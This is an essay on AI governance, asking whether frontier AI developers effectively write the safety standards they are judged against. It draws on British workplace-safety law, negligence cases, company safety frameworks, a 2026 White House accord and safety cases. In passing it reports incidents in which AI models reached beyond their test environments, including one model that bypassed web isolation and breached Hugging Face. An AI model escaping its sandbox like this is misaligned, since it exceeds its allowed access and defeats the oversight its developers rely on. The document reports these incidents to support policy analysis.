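# Whether frontier AI developers write the safety standards they are judged by

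## How good practice becomes the yardstick for frontier safeguards

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models could help someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, so the developers use safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures that lower the risk from a model. Examples include a filter that blocks questions about weapon designs and a rule that a senior committee must approve each release. Regulators, courts and auditors may have to decide whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The most readily available standard for judging them is usually good practice, meaning the ways of controlling a risk that a competent authority or the field accepts as adequate.

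A handful of companies develop frontier AI, and they wrote much of the field's practice themselves. A developer could therefore pass the test by matching a standard that it and its closest rivals set. Whether that happens depends on how regulators and courts come to use practices from a company's own documents in their judgements. British workplace safety law is a useful starting point because its regulator has documented this process.

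### Why the law looks to practice

Britain's main workplace safety statute, the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, requires employers to protect their workers and outsiders whom the work may affect "so far as is reasonably practicable". The duty to outsiders is in the section on *General duties of employers and self-employed to persons other than their employees*.

"Reasonably practicable" is a stricter standard than it sounds. Under the Court of Appeal's test in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains in its staff guide *ALARP "at a glance"* (short for "as low as reasonably practicable") that the starting presumption is that the company adopts the measure, and that it may have to do so even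 when the costs exceed the benefits. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

Inspectors rarely make this comparison from scratch. In the great majority of cases, according to HSE, they compare what the company does with existing good practice, which stands in for a weighing that others have already done. The shortcut is attractive because risk and money are measured in different units and the estimates behind any formal calculation are unreliable, even more so for frontier AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which applies the British approach to frontier models, observes that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the severity of the risk infinite. It suggests using the test of gross disproportion to deal with this problem.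 The test is only a partial solution, because someone still has to estimate the risk, and an assessor who cannot do so will rely even more on what the industry does.

In negligence law too, a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care will often look at what others in the trade do, but American courts have long refused to treat custom as decisive. In the classic case, two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, lost two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so neither crew heard the forecasts that would have sent them into shelter. Only one towing line equipped its tugs with radios, though an adequate set was cheap and reasonably reliable. The appeal court still held the tugs liable in 1932, reasoning that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices (reproduced in Whitney, *The T.J. Hooper*). Judge Learned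 Hand went on to write that "Courts must in the end say what is required", a sentence quoted in a later opinion, *Antonio Nuzzo v. Rederi AS Wallenco*.

Legal scholars have applied the tugboat case to AI. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that voluntary AI standards already have potential legal force in the United States, because a court can use them as evidence of reasonable practice even where no statute requires them. They also stress the other half of the ruling, that common practice does not set the standard when it falls short of reasonable practice. *Operational Agency* (2026) goes further, arguing that a developer with safety logs and risk assessments available has a duty to act on them, whatever its competitors do. These are arguments by analogy, and how a court would estimate the cost of adding a missing safeguard to a frontier model is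 much less obvious than the price of a radio.

Some rules require the "state of the art", the best that current research and technology allow, which can go well beyond good practice. A method that one university group has shown to work may be state of the art before any company uses it. The EU Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code that providers of general-purpose AI models can use to show compliance with the EU AI Act, applies this standard to several of its central requirements, including testing models for dangerous capabilities.

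### What makes a practice "good"

HSE gives "good practice" a more specific meaning than the everyday one. *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) counts a way of controlling risk as good practice once HSE has "judged and recognised" that a company meets its legal duty by applying it properly in a case it fits. The definition does not specify who must write it. The guidance lists as sources HSE's own publications, standards from bodies such as ISO, guidance agreed by a trade federation or professional institution, and unwritten habits if they are well defined and established in a sector.

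The statute also separates writing a code of practice from approving one. HSE may approve a code "whether prepared by it or not", but it needs a minister's consent and must first consult other public bodies. It can later withdraw the approval by a similar procedure.

Recognition, the act by which a regulator, court or auditor accepts a written practice as the yardstick, can affect whether a company is found at fault. If prosecutors prove that a company ignored the relevant part of an approved code, the court will find the company at fault unless it can show that it complied with the law in some other way. HSE notes that a company that followed the code has done enough to comply with the law on the matters the code covers. A trade federation's text gains this status when HSE approves it, even though its wording stays the same.

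Before accepting a practice, HSE must be satisfied that it takes account of the risk to society as well as to individuals, and that the controls are feasible. HSE prefers practices that remove a hazard, or contain it by engineering, to those that rely on people following procedures. Industry is involved from the start, because HSE reaches its view by consensus after talking to employers, trade associations, trade unions, safety professionals, suppliers and other government departments.

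Even then, recognised practice is a floor. Where one event could harm many people and the circumstances fall partly outside what the practice covers, HSE may require more. For a new technology there may be no relevant good practice at all, in which case the company follows whatever partly applies and then goes back to weighing risk against sacrifice. Its guidance on major hazards, HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, concedes that most guidance for onshore industries does not deal adequately with risks to the public. Frontier AI looks more like these hard cases than like the routine ones where the shortcut works well. (HSE is now reviewing its guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001 to 2003, though HSE does not intend to change the principles of the risk framework behind them.)

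Not every safety regulator makes recognition part of its definition of "good practice". NOPSEMA, which regulates Australia's offshore energy industry, has endorsed no codes in this way. According to IADC Lexicon's *Good practice*, NOPSEMA uses the term for any well-defined and established practice that an industrial sector has adopted. An industry can therefore create good practice in this sense through its own settled habits.

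### How the circle closes

For a frontier safeguard, the route from habit to yardstick could run like this:

1. A developer adopts a safeguard, such as a filter on questions about dangerous pathogens.
2. It describes the filter in its own published documents, chiefly its safety framework, which says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will then apply.
3. The drafter of a code, or an auditor, finds similar filters in several companies' documents and cites them as industry practice.
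4. An assessor judges the developers against that practice, and they meet it, because it came from them.

Nobody in this process has to ask whether the filter is good enough, so a pass doesn't show whether it is excellent or poor.

Parts of the process by which company practice becomes a standard are easy to observe. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of the science of AI risk, counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, more than half of them that year. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that many of the measures in these frameworks are voluntary. Company documents have also been cited as precedent. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* searched the frameworks and model documentation of over a dozen companies for passages matching the measures proposed for the EU Code.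 For most of the measures, it found relevant quotations from at least five companies. The study disclaims any view on legal compliance or on what the Code should contain, so it does not prove that company practice became the standard, but it does show how readily a company's description of its own conduct can become "industry precedent".

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that when the leading companies adopt best practices, others will treat them as the industry benchmark, and counts this as a reason to concentrate policy on the frontier. This is an efficient way to raise everyone else's standards if the leaders' practices are sound, but it does nothing to check the leaders themselves.

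Dividing the process into four roles shows where a check could go. Someone writes the practice, someone recognises it as the yardstick, someone applies it by judging a particular company's safeguards against it, and someone enforces the verdict with a fine, an order or a refusal of permission. In British workplace safety, a trade federation might write the practice, HSE recognises it, an inspector applies it, and the courts can enforce the verdict.

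Recognition, the power to decide which text counts as the yardstick, matters most of the four. If developers alone hold that power, they are judged against their own choice, even when an independent auditor applies the yardstick rigorously and a court enforces it strictly. Having an outsider write the text does not help much if developers can still pick which outsider's text counts. But if an outsider has real power to refuse the text, the choice of yardstick is not the developers' alone, even if they wrote every word.

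An outside official who approves whatever most companies do has handed the decision back to them. This can happen more subtly when the official approves a document that itself relies on industry practice. The European Commission formally approved the EU Code as an adequate tool on 1 August 2025, and providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, according to the law firm Metaverse Law. Yet the Code's glossary, as given in Zacherl's unofficial edition, *Code of Practice* (2025), defines "best practice" by what providers accept and the "state of the art" as whatever goes beyond that. The Commission's approval of the Code therefore leaves open who decides which practices meet those definitions.

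Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, found that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to settle which measures count as state of the art, or what to do when experts disagree. They propose that the state of the art should emerge from scientific argument among scholars, civil society, independent experts and companies. To qualify, a measure would have to be technically feasible, proportionate in its burden and open to independent scrutiny. The EU's AI Office would assess proposed measures with help from a panel of scientists. The Future Society, a think tank that worked on the proposal, wants the Office to keep a register of the measures that pass. This would let outsiders decide which measures qualify, provided the Office had enough expertise to disagree with the companies.

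### Three developers and one filter

In a hypothetical case, three developers each receive 100,000 dangerous requests a year and use a filter that stops 90% of them, so 10,000 get through at each company. A better filter on the market stops 99% and would let through only 1,000. Each developer could afford the extra £2 million a year it would cost, but none has bought it.

If common practice is the yardstick, each of the three developers can pass by pointing to the other two. A fourth company whose filter stopped only 80% would still fail, but no company would fail for neglecting something that all the leading companies neglect.

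An outside recogniser would start from the 9,000 extra requests that the better filter would stop. Suppose that, on average, one in 9,000 leads to harm worth £10 million. The better filter then averts £10 million of expected harm a year at each company for £2 million, so the recogniser makes it the standard. If the filter cost £15 million instead, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Companies might still have to adopt it under the British test, because £15 million is not clearly grossly disproportionate to a £10 million benefit. HSE sets no fixed ratio, and allows costs to exceed benefits by more as the risk grows.

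| Share of dangerous requests stopped | Verdict by common practice | Verdict by outside recogniser, at £2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (a fourth company) | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| 90% (all three developers) | Adequate | Inadequate |
| 99% (nobody yet) | Adequate | Adequate |

The tug case is a slightly weaker precedent here than it first appears. One towing line did carry radios, and the court relied on that fact to say that those who thought the device necessary were right and the rest were too slack. No developer in the example has bought the better filter, so a court would have to rely on Hand's broader remark that some precautions are so imperative that even universal neglect is no excuse.

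If one developer buys the 99% filter, its rivals immediately look negligent on the court's reasoning. HSE, however, tells its inspectors that a high standard adopted by a few companies is not enforceable until HSE has evaluated and recognised it, and that a company that volunteered for more may drop back to the accepted level. This makes some sense, because companies will experiment more freely if they are not bound to keep what they try. But it also means the 99% filter stays optional until the recognising body acts.

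The outsider who recognises good practice also has to know about the filter. Someone must establish that it stops 99% without blocking large numbers of legitimate users. If only the three developers can run that test, the outsider will decide largely on their evidence.

### Practitioners as authors

None of this makes it suspicious for practitioners to write standards. Engineers help to write engineering standards, and doctors largely define competent treatment. Under the *Bolam* test in English law, a professional is not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts as proper. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the test to AI developers and notes that the practice must also stand up to logical scrutiny, so a whole industry behaving illogically would have no defence. Medicine has a further advantage that is not part of the legal test,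 because a great many doctors work for different employers and can contradict one another, whereas three companies racing to sell similar products provide a much narrower range of professional opinion.

The important question is therefore what checks apply to whoever writes the standards, and there are four main positions on it. Some would let developers define good practice, because they know the models best and can revise a safeguard quickly. Others favor enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules and the state holds it to them. A third group prefers private standard-setters or verifiers that are separate from any one developer and supervised by a public agency. A fourth would have public bodies define the required safeguards themselves, with developers supplying evidence and advice.

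## Who wrote the safety practices now in use

All four positions share the assumption that developers wrote most of the safety practices now in use. The record since 2023 largely supports this, although outsiders supplied several of the main ideas and governments published some of the best-known documents. Asking who proposed, drafted and approved each document, and who can change it, helps show how much of the work developers did.

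### The first commitments and frameworks

The earliest documents date from July 2023 to May 2024. Newer versions and a few laws have since made them outdated, but most later documents keep their structure.

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. White House officials negotiated the text with the companies. The companies promised to have experts attack their models in search of flaws before release (red-teaming), to guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. They also promised to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards and best practices, and within days four of the seven announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

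The idea behind today's safety frameworks came from ARC Evals, a nonprofit team that tested models for dangerous capabilities and is now called METR. In September 2023, it set out the concept of a "responsible scaling policy". A company with such a policy decides in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous for its current safeguards. It tests for them as its models improve, and it stops if a model reaches one before better safeguards are ready. For example, it might promise to pause if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon and the company could not yet prevent thieves from copying the model. ARC Evals was independent of the developers, but it had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI.

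Anthropic published the first full policy of this kind in the same month. It sorted models into safety levels adapted from the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework*, which rated models from low to critical risk in areas such as cybersecurity. Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. The three documents look alike, but each company chose its own thresholds, tests and safeguards.

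Governments picked up the idea quickly. In October 2023, days before the first international AI safety summit, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a list of nine processes that began with responsible capability scaling. Officials wrote the paper, but they took much of the content from what leading companies already did or had promised, along with outside research. Within days, researchers at the University of Cambridge had scored the companies' published policies against the list, so the companies were being judged partly by their own practices. A list that combines the best practices of several companies can be stricter than any one company's practices, and not all the companies scored well.

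In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the UK and South Korea, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The companies were to set the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. The governments secured a promise that the frameworks would be published, but left the companies to write them.

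| Document | Proposed by | Drafted by | Approved by | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | White House | Officials and companies, in negotiation | Seven companies at first | No set procedure |
| Responsible scaling concept, September 2023 | ARC Evals (now METR) | ARC Evals | Nobody; companies were free to adopt it | ARC Evals, for its own text |
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Anthropic, using the ARC Evals concept | Anthropic | Anthropic's board | The board, after consulting a trust that helps to choose directors |
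| UK paper on emerging processes, October 2023 | UK government | UK government, drawing on company practice | UK government | UK government |
| OpenAI's framework, December 2023 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's framework, May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments | Governments, with companies | 16 companies at first | No set procedure |

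The power to change a document matters because all three company frameworks have gone through several versions, and the companies have loosened some of the original promises. A regulator could object to a revision, but in 2024 it could not block one.

Most of the dozen or more company frameworks cover the same few severe dangers, usually biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Since January 2026 a California law, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but they still decide what thresholds to put in it.

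### The offer at the G7

In June 2026, the heads of several AI companies sat with heads of government at the G7 summit in Evian, France, and proposed that governments share the job of setting standards. According to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a "U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the countries not to "splinter" into separate rules, and Sam Altman of OpenAI told them not to hand their responsibilities to "AI labs like mine".

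The offer left open who would write the standards. A US-led body might be a public agency with company advisers or a committee of companies with a government official attending, and these would give developers very different amounts of control. Brookings recommended accepting the offer if governments and civil society take part in the process and the results are enforceable. Its precedents come from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and countries that ignored them could be blacklisted. National regulators enforce the international capital rules for banks.

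These precedents support the case for enforcement better than they settle what an AI safety standard should contain. The behavioral standards that Brookings had in mind mostly concern competition, such as fair access to computing power, and a company could meet all of them with a poor filter on questions about pathogens. (Google and Meta are among the institution's donors, which it discloses, though the recommendation goes further than either company would probably like.)

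OpenAI made its own proposal to the US government in the same month, *A blueprint for a federal framework*. It argues that democratic processes should settle the main choices, and concedes that no company can match the government's classified intelligence or its expertise on weapons. But it also cites the voluntary White House commitments, and developers' testing partnerships with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as evidence that many "building blocks" of a federal framework already exist. If Congress built on those commitments, the law would include text that the companies had helped to negotiate.

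Outsiders have had little chance to judge how much of the government's own approach came from companies. In August 2026 the White House convened OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to clear up confusion over the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government did not publish its rulebook and that smaller labs were unhappy about this.

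### The White House Accord

The authorship of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much better known. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general. The signing followed a series of embarrassing disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had reached beyond their test environments.

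Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, came up with the accord. The first report, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), traced it to a state dinner for China's president the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) draws the rest of the account from that story and a second one in Politico. Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and the idea came out of their conversation. He then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and circulated a draft before the companies' lunch with Trump. Huang gathered support among the guests. Two of Politico's sources added that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

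This account relies on anonymous sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. But it is fairly solid, because two newsrooms reached the same conclusion, Gold with three sources and Politico with five. It is also the clearest case on record of a developer proposing and drafting a document that the public might use to judge developers.

The accord fills one page, plus signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

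1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It also ensures that its models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal checking team.** Staff verify that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
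3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the staff who run the controls, receive reports from them and from both sets of auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The company designs the controls in the first of the four layers, and the other three layers check those controls. In the earlier example, a developer uses a 90% filter when a 99% one is on the market. The internal team could confirm that the filter works as intended, the auditor could agree, and the board committee could receive two favorable reports without anyone considering the better filter. A conscientious auditor might mention the better filter, but would have no agreed standard to cite.

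According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), the six companies had already put several of the practices into effect. These practices did not always work. In August OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An auditor who tested that mechanism properly might have caught the flaw, so an outside check could be valuable even without a common standard.

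A common standard may come later, because the six companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on shared safety standards and good practice. This nearly repeats the 2023 promise to set up or join a forum. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, so voluntary standards that the six companies agree on in 2027 could become the first draft of legislation some years later.

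Congress could have worked from the principles and legislative proposals that a House task force on AI had already published, but Johnson told reporters that technical progress and an "elusive" consensus had made them obsolete, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump said he was relying on the companies because models are very complex and outsiders would find it hard to get into them. He called the accord "morally binding", but it had no penalty for breaking it and, in September, no timetable.

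### The December deadlines

The timetable arrived on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each of the six companies agreed to do:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
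- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These commitments have dates that anyone can check, and the government helped set them. The minimum standards are internal to each company, however, so there could be six different minimums. Each company is due to hire its auditor a month before the deadline for its standards. The auditors could use that time to push for stricter standards while the companies are still writing them, but a company could equally choose an auditor and then tell it what to measure. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

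### Critics and supporters of the accord

In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (October 2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator who is now at Brookings, objects that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December dates have strengthened his objection. The list of deadlines includes neither a shared minimum standard nor a right for the government to reject a weak one, though a government that wanted to take the decision away from the companies could have asked for either.

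Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the outside assessments but points out that the accord does not define who may carry them out, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. An assessor might have helped design the controls under review, or agreed to a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Two developers could then keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and independent review of the assessors' work.

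Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so rules of this kind would probably bring it business. Even so, the accord does lack them. Its four layers closely resemble the way listed companies handle their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. But in accounting, rules that the audited company did not write determine who counts as an independent auditor and what the accounts must show.

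Other critics want the state to do more. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that voluntary self-regulation will need either binding enforcement or federal oversight. Only oversight could change what the standards contain, and only if the overseer can reject them. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, goes further and sees legal liability and regulation as part of the only way to reduce the harm.

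Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more favorable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), which uses the accord's other title, he sees it as a path towards a self-regulation standard for frontier AI. He thinks it is a positive step in many ways, but that it leaves other questions of governance unanswered. On this view, the developers' involvement is part of the appeal. The accord got six fierce competitors to accept outside auditors and board oversight within about a week of the first conversation, while Congress was at an impasse.

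The signatories disagree with the administration about whether the work is finished. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated it as mission accomplished.

### How much of the work was the developers' own

Many of the ideas behind frontier developers' safety practices came from outside the companies. A nonprofit worked out the link between dangerous capabilities and required safeguards, and the UK and South Korean governments got 16 companies to promise frameworks based on that link. Safety levels came from biology, and the accord's layers came from corporate auditing. Red-teaming was a military and cybersecurity practice long before AI companies adopted it. These origins are evidence against the claim that developers invented the whole system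 to judge themselves leniently.

The claim that developers write their own standards is much better supported for the parts that determine whether a company passes. These parts set how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous, which test shows this, and how well a safeguard must work. Developers decided all three in their own frameworks. The Seoul commitments and the accord left these decisions to developers, and the UK paper described processes without setting the levels. METR's concept was a template without numbers, so two companies could both follow it faithfully and still disagree about whether the same model was safe to release.

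"Developers" is also too broad a word for the companies that wrote the most recent document. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch at which the companies agreed the accord, but neither company signed. If the signatories' best practices become the industry benchmark, Microsoft, Amazon and many smaller labs will be judged by a standard that six other companies wrote. Nvidia, which helped to shape the text, mainly sells chips and has far less at stake in how frontier models are judged.

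Governments had several opportunities to fill in the missing numbers and mostly declined. Lobbying may explain some of this, but the task was also difficult because in 2023 hardly anyone outside the companies had enough access to the strongest models to say where a threshold should go or to test whether a safeguard worked.

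## The case for letting developers define good practice

The best argument for letting developers define good practice is that they have access that outsiders lack, a gap that held governments back in 2023. Developers see their models before anyone else and hold the training data, internal test results and records of incidents that never became public. They also know which safeguards they tried and abandoned, information that outsiders can't get from a published safety framework. On this view, an outsider who writes a rule is working from older models and a selective account of them, so the rule may be obsolete or wrong by the time it takes effect.

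Rules about AI can age quickly. One example of a specific rule in *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is a requirement to train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Much of the work on making models refuse harmful requests had relied on this method. Yet the same chapter cites research suggesting that changing how a model represents harmful behavior internally may be more effective. If a regulator had written the older method into law, a company could have complied by using it alone.

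Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google, said in 2023 that nobody in government could get AI oversight right and that he would "much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries", according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. President Trump gave a similar reason for relying on the companies when they signed the White House Accord. In public, the developers ask for less than Schmidt proposed, as Altman's remarks at the G7 and OpenAI's blueprint show. But the accord's signatories have promised to agree on shared standards, so they will do much of the work of defining good practice whether or not they claim a right to.

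Brookings replied to Schmidt that online platforms had made the same case for 20 years, and that the results included invasions of privacy and the spread of misinformation. That record is a good reason to doubt the companies' motives, but it doesn't show that anyone else knew enough to write better rules.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues, most of whom work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, make the argument more carefully. They compare high-level principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a fixed protocol for testing dangerous capabilities. Rules are clearer and easier to enforce, but companies can game them, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. Under a principle, each company has to work out how to comply. This gives it a reason to invent better safeguards, but the regulator then has to judge each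 company's approach individually.

They recommend starting mostly with principles in legislation, agency regulations and even voluntary standards, which would normally contain the detail. A standards body may lack both the expertise and the access to specify how a developer should screen its training data for dangerous material. For some safeguards, it could instead set a target, such as how well a model must resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass its safeguards). Some rules are already possible, such as those on what information developers must report. More principles would become rules as practices settled and regulators gained expertise.

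The recommendation rests on seven stated assumptions, most of which favor giving developers discretion. Risks are changing quickly and many safety practices are immature. Developers are best placed to improve those practices because they employ many of the leading safety researchers, pay them well and can give them unrestricted access to models. Regulators know much less than developers do, and the few companies involved are rich enough to cope with vague requirements.

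But the authors also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. Competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety, and the harm from an accident could exceed anything a developer could pay. Unlike Schmidt, they therefore want regulators to have powers to investigate and correct company practices, and they suggest that some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices.

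Their argument depends most on the remaining assumption, that regulators can judge whether a safeguard is adequate even when they could not have designed it. This assumption has some merit, since a mathematician can check a proof that she could never have found. However, a proof contains everything she needs to check it, whereas a developer's test report may leave out tests that went badly or that nobody ran. The assumption therefore depends on how much access regulators have, as well as on how skilled outside evaluators are.

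American nuclear regulation is an awkward precedent for this approach. Regulators began with specific rules for reactors and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come to seem too burdensome. This supports the general doubt about rules, but Schuett and colleagues recommend moving in the opposite direction for AI. They point out an important difference, which is that the US military developed nuclear technology first, so the regulators started out knowing more than the industry did.

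### Making developers argue that they are safe

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how a regulator could enforce a broad principle. In a safety case, the developer sets out its reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. The two papers share three authors, so they are closer to one view than to two independent ones.

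A case has four parts:

- **Scope:** the model, its safeguards, and who will be able to use it.
- **Objective:** what "safe enough" means. One illustrative objective is a chance below one in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
- **Argument:** why the evidence shows that the model meets the objective.
- **Evidence:** test results, expert judgements, plans for handling incidents, and so on.

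A developer can most easily argue that its model is not capable enough to cause the harm. That argument becomes harder to make as models improve. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI would have had trouble making it about cyberattacks. The developer must then argue that its safeguards can control the model, or that the model will reliably behave well. Buhl and colleagues conceded in 2024 that nobody had well-established methods for supporting either argument.

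A company can follow its own safety framework by doing what it promised. A safety case would also require the company to justify the promise, including why it set its capability thresholds where it did, which is one of the decisions that governments have mostly left to companies.

The regulator can also learn from the safety cases. If a developer showed in 2027 that a 99% filter works on its newest model, the regulator could require that filter the following year for all models of similar capability, while even newer models would still need their own safety cases. Buhl and colleagues propose gradually replacing safety cases with rules in this way. Developers would in effect draft good practice, but the regulator would decide which parts become the standard.

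In several industries, including nuclear power and rail, a regulator must approve a safety case before it grants a license. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical research on whether they are, and critics think they give a false sense of assurance. A regulator that never has to write rules may also fail to develop its own expertise and come to depend on the industry's.

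In a regulated industry, the regulator normally sets the objective and the developer chooses how to meet it. I think developers' expertise is a much stronger reason to let them choose the method than to let them set the objective.

A developer may know better than anyone how to build a filter, and may know that it stops 90% of dangerous requests. But it can't determine through engineering whether the public should accept the 10,000 that still get through each year.

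### Knowing, sharing and serving the public

The argument that developers should define good practice because of their expertise combines three separate claims: that they know more, that they will share what they know, and that they will use it in the public interest.

The best-supported argument is that developers know more, but this is truer of models than of the dangers those models might create. OpenAI concedes that the government knows more about weapons. A developer can measure how often its filter blocks questions about pathogens, but a government scientist may be better at judging which answers would help an attacker. Each developer also knows far more about its own models than about its rivals'.

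It is more doubtful that developers can or will share what they know. Buhl and colleagues note that some of this knowledge is tacit, so developers may struggle to convey it even under a legal duty to report. Other information is commercially valuable or would expose the company to blame. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI did disclose embarrassing failures in 2026, which counts in their favor, but outsiders cannot tell how many incidents companies kept to themselves. If knowledge cannot leave a company, only that company can act on it, which is a reason to let developers define good practice, but nobody else can then check whether the company acted on it well.

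The claim about the public interest is the weakest, and Schuett and colleagues assume the opposite. Safeguards slow a developer's releases and frustrate its customers, while most of the harm from a missing safeguard falls on other people. A developer could sincerely want to be safe and still choose less protection than the public would.

Brookings recounts that in 2023, nine days after asking the US Senate for an agency to license powerful AI, Altman warned that OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, called this blackmail. Officials could not easily tell whether the warning was accurate technical advice, a bargaining position, or both, because the people who knew most about the cost of complying also stood to gain from looser rules.

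### A model of the biased expert

Economists have a standard model of this problem. It is only an illustration when applied to safeguards, and its numbers are not estimates for any real developer.

Let s be the right level of safeguards for a new model, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the strictest available). The public considers every value of s equally likely. The developer knows s but prefers a weaker level, s − b, where b is its bias. If the level chosen is a, the public's loss is (a − s)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The public could deal with the developer in four ways.

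**Ignore the developer.** The public's best guess is 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or 0.083.

If the public asks the developer for advice, the developer can say anything without penalty, and the public then decides. If the public believed exact reports, a developer with b = 0.1 whose model needed 0.7 would report 0.6. The public would learn to add 0.1, the developer would start reporting 0.5, and the reports would soon mean nothing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) shows that in equilibrium the expert, here the developer, reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) derives the ranges, each 4b shorter than the one below it. The most informative equilibrium has N ranges, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b < 1, and the public's average loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

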